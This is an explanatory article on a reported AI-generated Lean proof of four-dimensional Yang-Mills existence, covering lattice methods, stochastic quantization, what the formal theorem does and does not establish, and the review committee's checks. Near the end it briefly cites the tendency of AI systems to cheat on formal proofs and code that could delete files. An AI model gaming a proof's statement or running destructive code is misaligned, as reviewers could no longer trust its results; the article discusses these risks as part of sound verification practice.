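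The argument fails in higher dimensions because more plaquettes meet at each link, four in three dimensions and six in four dimensions. Integrating over a link then couples all of them, and the result is no longer a product of plaquette weights.

The continuum limit can also be controlled in higher dimensions for the group U(1) without charges. Leonard Gross proved that the lattice theory converges in three dimensions to the free electromagnetic field, which has no interactions, and Bruce Driver extended the analysis to four dimensions.

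For a long time, mathematicians described the two-dimensional theory only through the joint probabilities of its loops. In 2019, Ilya Chevyrev constructed the random gauge field $A$ itself on a torus. The theory is no longer exactly solvable when a Higgs field, which gives mass to gauge particles, is added. Bringmann and colleagues constructed the theory with a Higgs field by another method in November 2026.

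### Random evolution in a fictitious time

The method is stochastic quantization, which Giorgio Parisi and Yong-Shi Wu proposed in 1981 as a way to study gauge theories without fixing a gauge. It is easiest to see for a single number $x$ with energy $E(x)$. Let $x$ move downhill while random noise $\xi$ pushes it about:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-E'(x)+\xi .$$

The density $P$ of many such particles changes according to

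$$\partial_tP=\partial_x\Big(E'P+\tfrac12\,\partial_xP\Big) .$$

For $P\propto e^{-2E}$ the bracket vanishes, so this distribution does not change. One can therefore define a distribution by running the process for a long time, without ever writing down the integral. For a gauge field, $t$ is a fictitious extra time, and the equation has the schematic form

$$\partial_tA=\Delta A+gA\,\partial A+g^2A^3+\xi .$$

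The original equation lacks part of the smoothing term $\Delta A$, because moving $A$ in a pure gauge direction does not change the energy, so nothing damps the noise in that direction. A gauge transformation that changes with $t$ supplies the missing part without changing the physics. The products of $A$ are also infinite and need counterterms. *Stochastic quantisation of Yang-Mills* (Chevyrev, 2022) reviews how to choose these in two and three dimensions so that gauge-equivalent starting fields lead to gauge-equivalent random evolutions. The three-dimensional result comes from *Stochastic quantisation of Yang-Mills-Higgs in 3D* (2022), by Ajay Chandra, Chevyrev, Martin Hairer and Hao Shen, which also includes a Higgs field.

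These results hold for short times, and the solution might become infinite later. In $\varphi^4$ theory the term $-\varphi^3$ prevents this. A solution of $y'=-y^3$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2t}$ at time $t$, however large it was at the start. Yang-Mills theory has no comparable damping. In two dimensions, Chevyrev and Shen ruled out blow-up for the pure theory, but they relied on the distribution that the theory's exact solution provides. Bringmann and colleagues had no such distribution to rely on when they included the Higgs field. They used the fact that without noise the equation steadily reduces the action, and showed that the noise does not undo this. They then proved that the process has exactly one stationary distribution, and called the theory the first standard Euclidean theory to be constructed only in this way. In three dimensions nobody has ruled out blow-up, so the process has not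 yet provided a distribution.

In four dimensions the method already fails at short times. If one zooms in to a length $\ell$ and rescales $A$ so that $\Delta A$ and the noise keep their strength, the term $gA\,\partial A$ acquires a factor $\ell^{(4-d)/2}$ and $g^2A^3$ a factor $\ell^{4-d}$. When $d<4$ these factors shrink with $\ell$, which lets Hairer's theory of regularity structures describe the solution at short distances with finitely many expressions built from the noise. Each extra power of $g$ makes these expressions smoother by one derivative in two dimensions and by half a derivative in three. In four dimensions the factors equal 1, so every order is as rough as the one before and the list of expressions never ends. Asymptotic freedom weakens the interaction at short distances, but only logarithmically, and using it would require tracking the coupling from scale to scale.

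### Work in 2025 and 2026

Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, most human work on four dimensions dealt with parts of the problem or with easier limits. *The Bałaban variational problem in the non-linear sigma model* (2024) studies Balaban's background field for a theory whose field takes values on a sphere. Such models can be asymptotically free in two dimensions, so they are a good test of the method without gauge symmetry.

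Chatterjee proved in 2026 that a simplified SU(2) theory with a Higgs field has a continuum limit in two or more dimensions, if the coupling goes to zero fast enough as the lattice is refined. Fred Rajasekaran, Oren Yakir and Yanxin Zhou soon extended this to other compact groups. But the limit is Gaussian, so its particles do not interact. Asymptotic freedom requires the coupling to decrease much more slowly, at a logarithmic rate.

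*Uniqueness and universality of the continuum limit in 4D SU(N) Yang-Mills* (Faizal, June 2026) announced a unique continuum limit in four dimensions that does not depend on the choice of cutoff. According to the abstract, the result depends on "standard constructive hypotheses", which include reflection positivity, clustering and spectral regularity. Reflection positivity is a theorem for Wilson's lattice theory, but a construction has to prove the other two, so the argument, even if correct, does not settle whether the theory exists.

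Balaban's program remained the most developed route to the continuum limit in four dimensions, and OpenAI's proof builds partly on it, according to Bringmann and colleagues. The table lists the main earlier results and the November 2026 result in two dimensions.

| Result | Dimension | Volume | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\varphi^4$ theory (Nelson, Glimm, Jaffe, Feldman, Osterwalder) | 2 and 3 | Infinite | A gauge field; in four dimensions the limit is free |
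| U(1) gauge field with a Higgs field (King) | 2 and 3 | Infinite | Some of the axioms; a non-commuting gauge group |
| Pure Yang-Mills theory, exact solution | 2 | Plane and closed surfaces | A method that works in higher dimensions |
| Yang-Mills-Higgs theory (Bringmann and colleagues) | 2 | Torus | Infinite volume; higher dimensions |
| Stochastic Yang-Mills-Higgs process (Chandra, Chevyrev, Hairer, Shen) | 3 | Torus | Control at long times, and so the theory itself |
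| Uniform bounds for Yang-Mills theory (Balaban) | 3 | Torus | Limits of correlation functions |
| Uniform bounds for Yang-Mills theory (*Large field renormalization. II*) | 4 | Torus | Limits of correlation functions; a choice of couplings that gives an interacting limit |
| SU(2) correlation functions in the axial gauge (Magnen and colleagues) | 4 | Finite | Full convergence proofs; gauge-invariant fields; reflection positivity |
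| Conditional uniqueness of the limit (Faizal) | 4 | Estimates uniform in volume | Proofs of the hypotheses |

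## How OpenAI's proof builds the theory

OpenAI's proof, like Balaban's program, starts from a lattice. Whether its infinite-volume limit is unique is still an open question, which implies that the construction goes beyond a finite box. The exact wording of the theorem determines which gauge groups the proof covers.

The lemmas and estimates are in the Lean code and the informal proof. Antipov's outline of the committee's assessment doesn't reveal which method the model used at each step, but it does show what the proof has to achieve. Comparing this with the earlier results shows where the proof must go beyond them:

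| Task | Available before 2026 | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A finite starting theory | Wilson's lattice theory in a box | Nothing |
| Bounds uniform in the lattice spacing | Balaban's bounds on the total weight $Z$ | A choice of couplings that gives an interacting limit |
| Limits of correlation functions | An outline for SU(2) in a fixed gauge, in a finite box | Limits for gauge-invariant fields |
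| Full rotation symmetry | An argument that counts powers of the spacing | A proof for the correlation functions |
| Infinite volume | Convergent sequences of boxes at a fixed spacing | Bounds uniform in both the spacing and the box |
| An interacting limit | The one-loop formula for the coupling | A proof that the limit is not free |

Bringmann and colleagues say in a footnote that the proof builds partly on Balaban's work. The footnote is attached to a sentence about ultraviolet stability in four dimensions, so they probably had the bounds in the second row in mind, but they don't name particular results. If the proof does use those bounds, the Lean check settles whether they hold, but not necessarily whether Balaban's own papers have gaps, since the model could have repaired or replaced an argument.

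### From the total weight to correlation functions

Balaban's bounds concern $Z$, while the axioms concern correlation functions. To see how far apart these are, let the coupling vary slightly from place to place. Choose two separate regions and smooth functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ that vanish outside them, and replace $1/g^2$ in the lattice action by

$$\frac1{g^2}+J_1f_1(x)+J_2f_2(x) ,$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are small numbers. The total weight is now a function $Z(J_1,J_2)$. Each derivative with respect to $J_i$ brings down a factor $-O_i$, where

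$$O_i=2\sum_p f_i(p)\,\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{tr}\,(1-U_p)$$

is a lattice version of $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ averaged over region $i$, up to a constant factor. Differentiating the logarithm once in each variable gives

$$\frac{\partial^2\log Z}{\partial J_1\,\partial J_2}\bigg|_{J=0}=\langle O_1O_2\rangle-\langle O_1\rangle\langle O_2\rangle .$$

So the correlation of $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ between two regions measures how the total weight $Z$ responds when the coupling changes in both at once. The largest contributions to $\log Z$ come from the shortest distances. Each depends on the coupling in only one region, so it drops out when $\log Z$ is differentiated with respect to the couplings in both.

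A change in $1/g^2$ also has a finite effect on a lattice of any spacing. Adding a constant $J$ to $1/g^2$ everywhere changes the scale $\Lambda=\frac1a e^{-1/(2bg^2)}$ to $\Lambda e^{-J/2b}$. For SU(3), $J=0.097$ halves $\Lambda$, which doubles every physical length, however small the spacing $a$ is. This suggests that, in this normalization, the correlations of $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ should approach finite, non-zero values without multiplying them by a factor that depends on $a$.

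Upper and lower bounds on $Z$ do not prove this, because a function can stay between fixed limits and still be very steep. For example, $C\sin(J/\epsilon)$ never exceeds $C$, but its slope at zero is $C/\epsilon$. A stronger bound would be enough. Let

$$h(J_1,J_2)=\log\frac{Z(J_1,J_2)\,Z(0,0)}{Z(J_1,0)\,Z(0,J_2)} ,$$

which has the same mixed derivative as $\log Z$ at zero. Suppose that $h$ is analytic for complex $J_1$ and $J_2$ of size less than $r$, and that $|h|\le M$ there for every lattice spacing. Then Cauchy's formula bounds the correlation by $M/r^2$. It also follows that some sequence of spacings makes $h$ converge together with all its derivatives.

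To show that every sequence has the same limit, we compare neighbouring spacings. Let $\delta_n$ be the change in a correlation function when we halve the spacing for the $n$th time and retune the coupling. If the sum of all the $\delta_n$ is finite, the correlation converges. It isn't enough for $\delta_n$ to go to zero. As with the running coupling, errors of order $g^2$ per step shrink to zero but add up without limit, while errors of order $g^4$ have a finite sum.

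These conditions are sufficient, but OpenAI's proof may take another approach, for instance using Wilson loops. It still needs an argument of this strength, which Balaban's theorem doesn't supply.

### Infinite volume without a unique limit

The coupling in a large box becomes too strong for any expansion. A proof can still reach infinite volume, because showing that a limit exists requires much less than calculating it.

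Reflection positivity helps here. If the proof uses Wilson's action, it has this property at every spacing. Divide the box into $n=2^k$ equal slabs in one direction, join its opposite ends, and let $F$ be a quantity that depends only on the field in one slab. Schwarz's inequality gives

$$|\langle F\rangle|\le\langle(\Theta F)F\rangle^{1/2} ,$$

where $\Theta$ now reflects in a boundary of the slab. The product $(\Theta F)F$ occupies two neighbouring slabs. Reflecting this product gives four, and after $k$ rounds there is a copy of $F$ in every slab:

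$$|\langle F\rangle|\le\langle F_1F_2\cdots F_n\rangle^{1/n} .$$

Doing the same in the other three directions replaces the slabs with small blocks of volume $v$. Suppose the average on the right is at most $e^{C\,\mathrm{Vol}}$, where $\mathrm{Vol}=nv$ and $n$ now counts blocks. Then

$$|\langle F\rangle|\le e^{Cv} ,$$

and the size of the box has dropped out. A bound like $e^{C\,\mathrm{Vol}}$ can be crude at large distances. One can stop averaging at the size of a block, while the coupling is still weak, and estimate the remaining integral roughly, since it has a fixed number of variables per block and each ranges over a compact group.

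Once the averages are bounded independently of the box, they converge along some sequence of growing boxes. This argument applies to reflection-positive lattice theories in general, and the OpenAI proof may not use it. The argument shows how a proof could establish an infinite-volume limit without settling whether that limit is unique.

The Ising model, in which neighbouring sites prefer to agree, shows what can happen without uniqueness. At low temperature, a large box with $+1$ all along its edge has a positive average $m$ at its centre, and a box with $-1$ along its edge has the average $-m$. The difference survives in infinite volume. If one joins opposite sides instead, so that there is no edge, the limit is an equal mixture of the two. In this mixture the average at each site is zero, but the average of the product at two distant sites is $m^2$. More generally, an equal mixture of theories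 in which a field has averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ has a long-distance correlation of

$$\frac{m_1^2+m_2^2}{2}-\Big(\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}\Big)^2=\frac{(m_1-m_2)^2}{4} .$$

So clustering fails, and the quantum theory has more than one vacuum. Physicists expect pure Yang-Mills theory to have a single vacuum, but a proof that hasn't established uniqueness needs a separate argument for clustering.

Rotation symmetry raises a similar problem. A four-dimensional box with opposite sides joined allows only the same 192 rotations as the lattice, even after the spacing has gone to zero, so full rotation symmetry can return only in infinite volume. Rotating the lattice and the box together rotates every correlation function, and therefore the limit. If the limit does not depend on their orientation, the rotated limit equals the original one, and the theory is rotation invariant. If several limits are possible,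 however, a rotation might turn one into another.

Averaging over all the tilted versions would restore the symmetry, but it could create a mixture that violates clustering. The average could also violate reflection positivity, because each tilted theory is guaranteed to satisfy it only for its own tilted time direction. To establish full Euclidean invariance while leaving uniqueness open, a construction must avoid these problems, for example by controlling one chosen sequence of boxes.

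### Ruling out a free limit

The limit might also be free, which for SU(3) would mean eight independent copies of the electromagnetic field, without charges. In scalar $\varphi^4$ theory, one tests for a free limit by checking whether the field is Gaussian. This test doesn't work for $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$, which is not Gaussian even when the gluons are free, because it is then a sum of squares of Gaussian variables. Such squares are never negative and have lopsided distributions.

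A better test uses the fact that free gluons have no preferred length. Let $\rho(L)$ be the logarithm of the Wilson-loop ratio that served earlier to tune the coupling, which compares squares of side $L$ and $2L$ with $L\times2L$ rectangles. To lowest order in the coupling, one gluon travels between two points of the same loop. For SU(3), integrating its propagator over the sides of the rectangles gives

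$$\rho(L)\approx-0.088\,g^2 .$$

In a free theory $g$ is a constant, so $\rho$ has the same value for every $L$. In the interacting theory, $g^2$ depends on $L$. Doubling $L$ lowers $1/g^2$ by 0.097, which raises $g^2$ by about $0.097\,g^4$, so

$$\rho(2L)-\rho(L)\approx-0.0085\,g^4(L) .$$

At $g^2(L)=0.1$ the difference is about $-0.00009$. It is tiny, but any non-zero value rules out free gluons.

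A proof would have to show that $\rho(L)$ in the continuum limit follows its expansion through order $g^4$, with a remainder at most of order $g^6$. The $g^4$ term need not be known, because it changes only at order $g^6$ when $L$ doubles. The argument uses only short distances, where the coupling is weak, so one can rule out a free limit without understanding the strong coupling at large distances.

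Bounds on $Z$ cannot detect such a small effect. Assuming the one-loop formula does not establish the effect either, because it has yet to be shown that the correlation functions of the limit obey that formula.

### Credit for earlier work

Douglas and colleagues called the earlier work "not properly credited" but did not name the works or include a reply from OpenAI. Bringmann and colleagues had already mentioned the use of Balaban's work in a footnote before the proof was public. The complaint may therefore concern other authors, or the credit for individual steps in the submission.

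Checking a proof in Lean does not establish where its lemmas came from. The code records which lemmas a theorem depends on, but the kernel will accept a lemma taken from a 1985 paper whether or not the code cites that paper. To trace a lemma's origin, someone who knows the literature has to compare the arguments. This is harder than looking for matching statements, because a formal proof may split one published lemma into hundreds of small ones or prove it in greater generality.

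The missing credit also makes the proof harder to read. Specialists use references to known methods to decide which pages to skim and which to study. Without references, a reader may spend weeks on a technique that has been in print for forty years, or mistake it for one of the model's inventions. Balaban's methods could account for much of the table's second row, but the remaining rows need more than Balaban proved, so new ideas are more likely to be found there.

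### How far people understand the proof

The committee can vouch for the theorem but can't explain the whole argument for it. The length of the informal proof, which Lausson reports is 1,147 pages, could explain much of this. A reader who started on the day of the announcement would have had to read about 76 pages a day to finish by 10 November, when the committee published its assessment.

The reviewers used OpenAI's model Astra to read the code. This doesn't weaken the verification, but Lean does not check Astra's explanations. If Astra misdescribes why a lemma is true, the lemma is still proved, but the reader misunderstands the proof.

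The informal proof has the same weakness. The committee released it without assessing it, and Douglas and colleagues said in their 3 November statement that they were also checking whether the formalization "aligns with the informal treatment". If the two versions differ at some step, the theorem still stands, but the informal proof describes an argument that nobody has verified.

The committee plans to recruit more experts to assess both correctness and attribution. It also intends to hold meetings to help people understand the results, first for an extended group and eventually for the wider community.

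## What the formal theorem says, and whether the theory is Yang-Mills theory

An existence theorem is only as strong as the properties it demands. For a quantum field theory, two versions in Lean might look like this:

`theorem weak : ∃ S, Axioms S`

`theorem strong (G : GaugeGroup) : ∃ S, Axioms S ∧ IsYangMills G S`

Here `S` is a full set of Schwinger functions and `∃` means "there exists". This is a sketch with made-up names, and OpenAI's code is far longer. The kernel rules out gaps in the proof of either theorem, but it cannot check whether the conditions in `Axioms` and `IsYangMills` are strong enough.

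In ordinary mathematical language, a strong theorem for a group $G$ would read roughly as follows. There is a sequence of lattices, with spacings going to zero, box sizes going to infinity, and a coupling for each spacing, along which the averages of gauge-invariant lattice fields at separated points converge. The limits satisfy the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms, and at short distances they behave as asymptotic freedom predicts for $G$. The theorem requires only one such sequence, so it can hold even if it remains unknown whether the infinite-volume limit is unique.

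### The axioms one by one

Antipov's account of the committee's assessment does not cover the axioms one by one. The conclusion that the model constructed pure Yang-Mills theory would make little sense unless some version of each of the five axioms held, but most of them have stronger and weaker versions. The table compares these versions and shows what the lattice construction and the committee's findings imply for OpenAI's theorem.

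| Axiom | Full strength | Weaker version | What this means for OpenAI's theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regularity | One bound that covers every $S_n$, with growth at most like a power of $n!$ | A separate bound for each $S_n$, as in 1973 | Only the full version gives all of Wightman's axioms through the 1975 theorem |
| Euclidean invariance | All shifts and rotations | Shifts and the 192 lattice rotations | Harder to prove while other infinite-volume limits remain possible |
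| Reflection positivity | All combinations of the theory's fields at positive times | Wilson loops only, or single products of fields | Automatic if the lattice theory has Wilson's action |
| Symmetry | All permutations of the points | None | Automatic for averages of random quantities |
| Clustering | All products of the theory's fields | Some pairs of fields | Needs its own proof, because uniqueness is open |
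| Mass gap (an extra condition) | A positive minimum energy above the vacuum | None | Absent |

The choice of observables affects even the form of the axioms. In March 2026, seven months before OpenAI's announcement, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, presented a Lean proof that the free bosonic field in four dimensions satisfies the Glimm-Jaffe axioms. These are a variant of the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms that packs all the Schwinger functions into one quantity,

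$$Z(f)=\big\langle e^{\,i\varphi(f)}\big\rangle,\qquad \varphi(f)=\int f(x)\,\varphi(x)\,d^4x .$$

Expanding $Z(f)$ in powers of $f$ gives the Schwinger functions one after another. One of the axioms requires $Z(zf)$ to be finite and analytic for every complex number $z$. A free field easily satisfies this axiom.

The field $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ cannot satisfy this requirement, because its correlations grow so fast at short distances that $\varphi(f)$ has no finite mean square, even for a smooth $f$. A theorem about $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ therefore has to use Schwinger functions at separated points, as Osterwalder and Schrader did, instead of reusing the free-field formalization's axioms unchanged.

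### The free field as a counterexample

That formalization also shows how little it takes to prove `weak`. If `Axioms` means the Glimm-Jaffe axioms, the free field proves the theorem without any gauge theory. The free field still works if we also require a mass gap, because a free field of mass $m$ has a mass gap of exactly $m$. A careless formal version of the whole Clay problem would therefore be solved by the free field, which physicists have known since the early days of quantum field theory.

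*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal problem statements, contains one such version and warns that nothing ties it to Yang-Mills theory. Its gauge field stores the connection $A$ and the curvature $F$ independently, so $F$ need not be the curvature of $A$. Its Lie algebra has no bracket, so the statement cannot express the commutator $[A_\mu,A_\nu]$, which produces all the interactions. An arbitrary group, unrelated to the Hamiltonian, stands in for the symmetry group of special relativity. A two-dimensional toy model satisfies the existence statement.

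Until September 2026, the same statement also had the opposite fault. Its condition for a unique vacuum contradicted itself, so no theory could satisfy the list of conditions. Nobody could have proved existence, but a proof that every theory satisfying the list has a mass gap would have taken a few lines, since there were no such theories to check.

### What Jaffe and Witten ask for

In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten add conditions that connect the quantum theory to Yang–Mills theory. The quantum theory must have local fields that correspond to the gauge-invariant polynomials in $F$ and its covariant derivatives. At short distances, the correlation functions of these fields must agree with the predictions of asymptotic freedom and perturbation theory, which include the existence of a stress tensor and an operator product expansion, both explained below.

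We can see what each condition excludes by testing it on two theories that are not interacting Yang-Mills theory. One is the free scalar field of mass $m$. The other is a set of $N^2-1$ free gluons, which is what remains of SU($N$) Yang-Mills theory if the interaction vanishes in the continuum limit.

If "correspond" only means that every polynomial has a field with its name, the scalar theory meets the requirement, because one can attach the names to whatever fields it has. The theory of free gluons also meets it, and the naming is less arbitrary, because $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ and the other polynomials all make sense for free gluons once one subtracts the infinite parts.

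Asking for a field that is not Gaussian does not help either, since the square of a free field already passes.

### The logarithm at short distances

Short distances give a sharper test. Write $O=\mathrm{tr}\,F_{\mu\nu}F_{\mu\nu}$, with $F$ in the normalization in which $1/g^2$ multiplies the action. For one free gluon in the more common normalization, the correlation of $F_{\mu\nu}F_{\mu\nu}$ at distance $r$ is $48/(\pi^4r^8)$. There are $N^2-1$ gluons, and the change of normalization brings in a factor $g^4/4$. To lowest order in the coupling,

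$$\langle O(x)\,O(0)\rangle-\langle O\rangle^2\approx\frac{12\,(N^2-1)}{\pi^4}\,\frac{g^4(r)}{r^8} .$$

The power $r^{-8}$ rules out neither free gluons nor the scalar theory. Free gluons have it by construction. In the scalar theory, the operator $\varphi^4$, with its infinite parts subtracted, has the correlation $24\,G^4$, where $G$ is the correlation of $\varphi$ at two points. Since $G\approx1/(4\pi^2r^2)$ at short distances, this also grows as $1/r^8$.

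The factor $g^4(r)$ is what separates them from Yang-Mills theory. Multiply the correlation by $r^8$ and call the result $R(r)$. For the impostors, $R$ approaches a positive constant as $r\to0$. For SU(3) Yang-Mills theory, $R\approx0.99\,g^4(r)$, and each halving of $r$ raises $1/g^2$ by about 0.097. Starting from $g^2=0.5$:

| Halvings of $r$ | $g^2(r)$ | $R(r)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
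| 1 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.007 |

So $R$ goes to zero like $1/\ln^2(1/r)$. A formal theorem could state this as a limit.

Even an exact match of this correlation would not identify the theory. Any reflection-positive two-point function is also the two-point function of a Gaussian field, called a generalized free field. One can think of this field as a sum of independent free fields with a continuous range of masses, weighted to reproduce the function. If the two-point function decays to zero at large distances, the field satisfies all five axioms. A generalized free field with the two-point function of $O$ in the true Yang-Mills theory would therefore pass every test that involves only two points, including the logarithm. Its four-point correlations would differ from those of $O$, because only the Gaussian field's correlations reduce to products of two-point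 functions.

### The stress tensor and the operator product expansion

The stress tensor $T_{\mu\nu}$ is a local field that describes the density and flow of energy and momentum. Integrating its energy component over space gives the Hamiltonian. Both impostors have a stress tensor, so requiring one to exist excludes neither. A generalized free field usually has no stress tensor, because its energy depends on each of its component fields separately, and the sum of those fields at a point does not determine them individually.

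The trace $T_{\mu\mu}$ is more useful, because it measures how the theory responds to stretching. By the one-loop formula, stretching all lengths by a factor $1+\epsilon$ has the same effect as changing $1/g^2$ by $2b\epsilon$. In the action $1/g^2$ multiplies $-\tfrac12\int O$, so to lowest order

$$T_{\mu\mu}=b\,O ,\qquad b=\frac{11N}{48\pi^2},$$

up to a sign that depends on conventions. Free gluons have no preferred length, and their trace is zero. For the scalar field, the trace in the usual convention is proportional to $m^2\varphi^2$, whose correlation grows only as $1/r^4$. Both impostors fail.

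This relation also fixes a loose end in the previous test. If a theorem allows an arbitrary rescaling of $O$, the size of $R$ means nothing, though its logarithmic decrease still does. The stress tensor cannot be rescaled, because its integral has to be the energy. Combining the last two formulas with $g^2(r)=1/\big(2b\ln(1/r\Lambda)\big)$ gives

$$r^8\,\ln^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{r\Lambda}\Big)\,\Big[\langle T_{\mu\mu}(x)\,T_{\nu\nu}(0)\rangle-\langle T_{\mu\mu}\rangle^2\Big]\;\to\;\frac{3\,(N^2-1)}{\pi^4} .$$

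The constant $b$ cancels, and the limit is proportional to the number of gluons. It is about 0.09 for SU(2) and 0.25 for SU(3), so a theorem of this kind could also distinguish the two gauge groups.

The operator product expansion describes what two fields look like from far away when they are close together:

$$O(x)\,O(0)=\sum_i C_i(x)\,O_i(0) .$$

The $O_i$ are local fields and the $C_i$ are ordinary functions, most of which become less singular as $O_i$ becomes more complicated. The equation means that if one places other fields at fixed distant points and keeps enough terms, the error in the correlation function vanishes as fast as one likes when $x\to0$. A free theory has such an expansion too. For the scalar field it begins

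$$\varphi(x)\,\varphi(0)=G(x)+\varphi_2(0)+\cdots ,$$

where $\varphi_2$ is $\varphi^2$ minus its infinite average.

In a massless free theory, the coefficients are plain powers of $r$. In Yang-Mills theory they also depend on the running coupling $g^2(r)$, in a way that perturbation theory predicts. This condition is the most laborious to prove because it requires proving a separate claim for every pair of fields and every term. Jaffe and Witten state the conditions in prose, so anyone who formalizes them has to decide how many terms are enough.

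### Identifying the theory by its origin

A construction that starts from a lattice offers another criterion: the theory is Yang-Mills theory because it is a limit of Wilson's lattice theories. No choice of couplings is known to lead from those to the free scalar field. But free gluons pass, if one lets the coupling go to zero too fast. Suppose someone takes

$$\frac{1}{g^2(a)}=4b\,\ln\frac{1}{a\Lambda} ,$$

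which is twice the correct value. The one-loop formula then gives, at a fixed distance $L$,

$$\frac{1}{g^2(L)}=2b\,\ln\frac{1}{a\Lambda}+2b\,\ln\frac{1}{L\Lambda} .$$

The first term grows without limit as $a\to0$, so $g(L)$ goes to zero at every distance and the limiting theory has no interactions. It is still a limit of SU(3) lattice theories and, with suitably rescaled fields, satisfies the axioms.

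Forbidding the rescaling would close this loophole. By the formula for the correlation of $O$, the unrescaled correlation is proportional to $g^4(r)$, so it vanishes in the free limit. It also vanishes if the coupling stays so strong that correlations extend over only a few cells. If the one-loop picture is right, proving that the theory is a limit of Wilson's theories and that the unrescaled correlation of $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ is finite and non-zero would therefore exclude both kinds of triviality with one inequality. Such a theorem would be much easier to formalize than an operator product expansion.

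| Condition | Free scalar field | Free gluons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five axioms | Passes | Passes |
| Some field is not Gaussian | Passes | Passes |
| A field for every gauge-invariant polynomial | Passes if names are enough | Passes |
| A correlation that grows as $1/r^8$ | Passes, with $\varphi^4$ | Passes |
| The logarithm in $R(r)$ | Fails | Fails |
| A stress tensor | Passes | Passes |
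| A trace equal to $b\,\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ | Fails | Fails |
| An operator product expansion | Passes | Passes |
| Coefficients that contain $g^2(r)$ | Fails | Fails |
| A limit of Wilson's lattice theories | No known way to pass | Passes |
| Such a limit, with a non-zero correlation of unrescaled $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ | No known way to pass | Fails |

Theories other than Yang-Mills often satisfy conditions that only assert that something exists. The conditions that exclude them contain a number or a function that comes from the interaction.

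### The committee's stronger tests

OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak, though the construction passed the committee's stronger tests. In their 25 November statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question in such a case is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

The statement does not describe the tests or identify the theory that satisfied the first theorem without being Yang-Mills theory. Its wording suggests that the problem was in identifying the theory rather than in the axioms. The obvious candidate is a limit in which the interaction vanishes, since a theorem that asserts only a lattice limit with the right axioms cannot exclude it. The phrase "a bit" also suggests that the theorem was closer to `strong` than to `weak`, but this is a guess.

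A proof can pass a test that its theorem does not mention, because an existence theorem in Lean hides the object that the proof constructs. If all we know is that some integer satisfies $n^2=4$, we cannot conclude that $n=2$, even if the proof used 2, because $-2$ also works. Likewise, someone who has only the statement `∃ S, Axioms S` can use nothing about `S` except the axioms. To prove more, they have to go back to the particular `S` that the proof constructs and show that it has the extra property. The committee's finding means that the construction satisfies more than the theorem states.

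It is unclear whether the stronger tests are Lean theorems. If they are, Lean's kernel has checked that the construction passes them, and outsiders need only judge whether they are the right tests. If the committee argued any part of this on paper, that part depends on its five members having reasoned correctly, and they say they do not fully understand the proof.

The label "unassessed" applies to the material released on 25 November, not to the Lean proof that the committee had already reviewed. The title of Lausson (2026), *Un théorème « un peu trop faible » au départ*, nevertheless puts the weak theorem next to that label.

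After the announcement, 4gravitons suspected that persuading people would matter less than expected. The committee's experience partly supports the earlier expectation that persuasion would matter more, because the machine-checked proof survived the review but there was disagreement over what it proved.

### Checking Lean code written by AI

Two days after the release of the Lean code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog of the Xena project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. The post explains how to read claims that a computer has checked a theorem. Buzzard argues that Lean code provides real information, but that one has to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. He rejects both the view that Lean code makes a paper certainly correct and the view that a past bug in Lean and the tendency of AI systems to cheat make the code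 worthless.

Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. For example, the claim that $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n\ge3$ looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false and cannot be proved, even though it compiles.

Larger statements are harder to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines contain the essential definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, which Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully. In his view, the best evidence that the formal statement of the classification is correct is that Axiom's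 code proves it.

That argument works for a classification, because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave a real group off the list, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But a mistake that weakens the definition of Yang-Mills theory makes an existence theorem easier to prove, so the proof by OpenAI's model is no evidence that the definition is strong enough. Somebody has to read the definition and test whether theories other than Yang-Mills theory also satisfy it.

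The Lean code released with a paper sometimes leaves out the paper's main theorem. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, separate from the Yang-Mills material. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

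The next test is whether the code compiles, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, since code from an AI could in principle delete files.

The reviewers of the Yang-Mills proof made both of these checks and found the weakness in the theorem through the first. They also examined the code's dependencies. The comparison with the informal proof, which they mentioned in their 3 November statement, is unfinished.

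A check of a definition can also go out of date. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes the formalization of a conjecture that links the largest sporadic group to number theory. The project had to connect two large code libraries, and Guu found that a library can keep compiling while its definitions drift away from what people think they mean. People then build further results on definitions that nobody has reviewed, which Guu calls "semantic debt". Anyone who builds on OpenAI's definition of Yang-Mills theory should therefore use the version that the committee read, or repeat the committee's tests after each change.

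## Why the proof does not give a mass gap

The Osterwalder-Schrader axioms guarantee that no state has negative energy. A mass gap is a further property of the Hamiltonian $H$: apart from the vacuum, which has energy zero, every state has energy at least $\Delta$. In terms of the spectrum, the set of possible energies,

$$\mathrm{spec}(H)\subset\{0\}\cup[\Delta,\infty),\qquad \Delta>0 ,$$

and the vacuum is the only state of energy zero. Jaffe and Witten call the largest such $\Delta$ the mass $m$ and require it to be finite. Without this condition, a theory with no states except the vacuum would qualify, since its spectrum has no second value at all.

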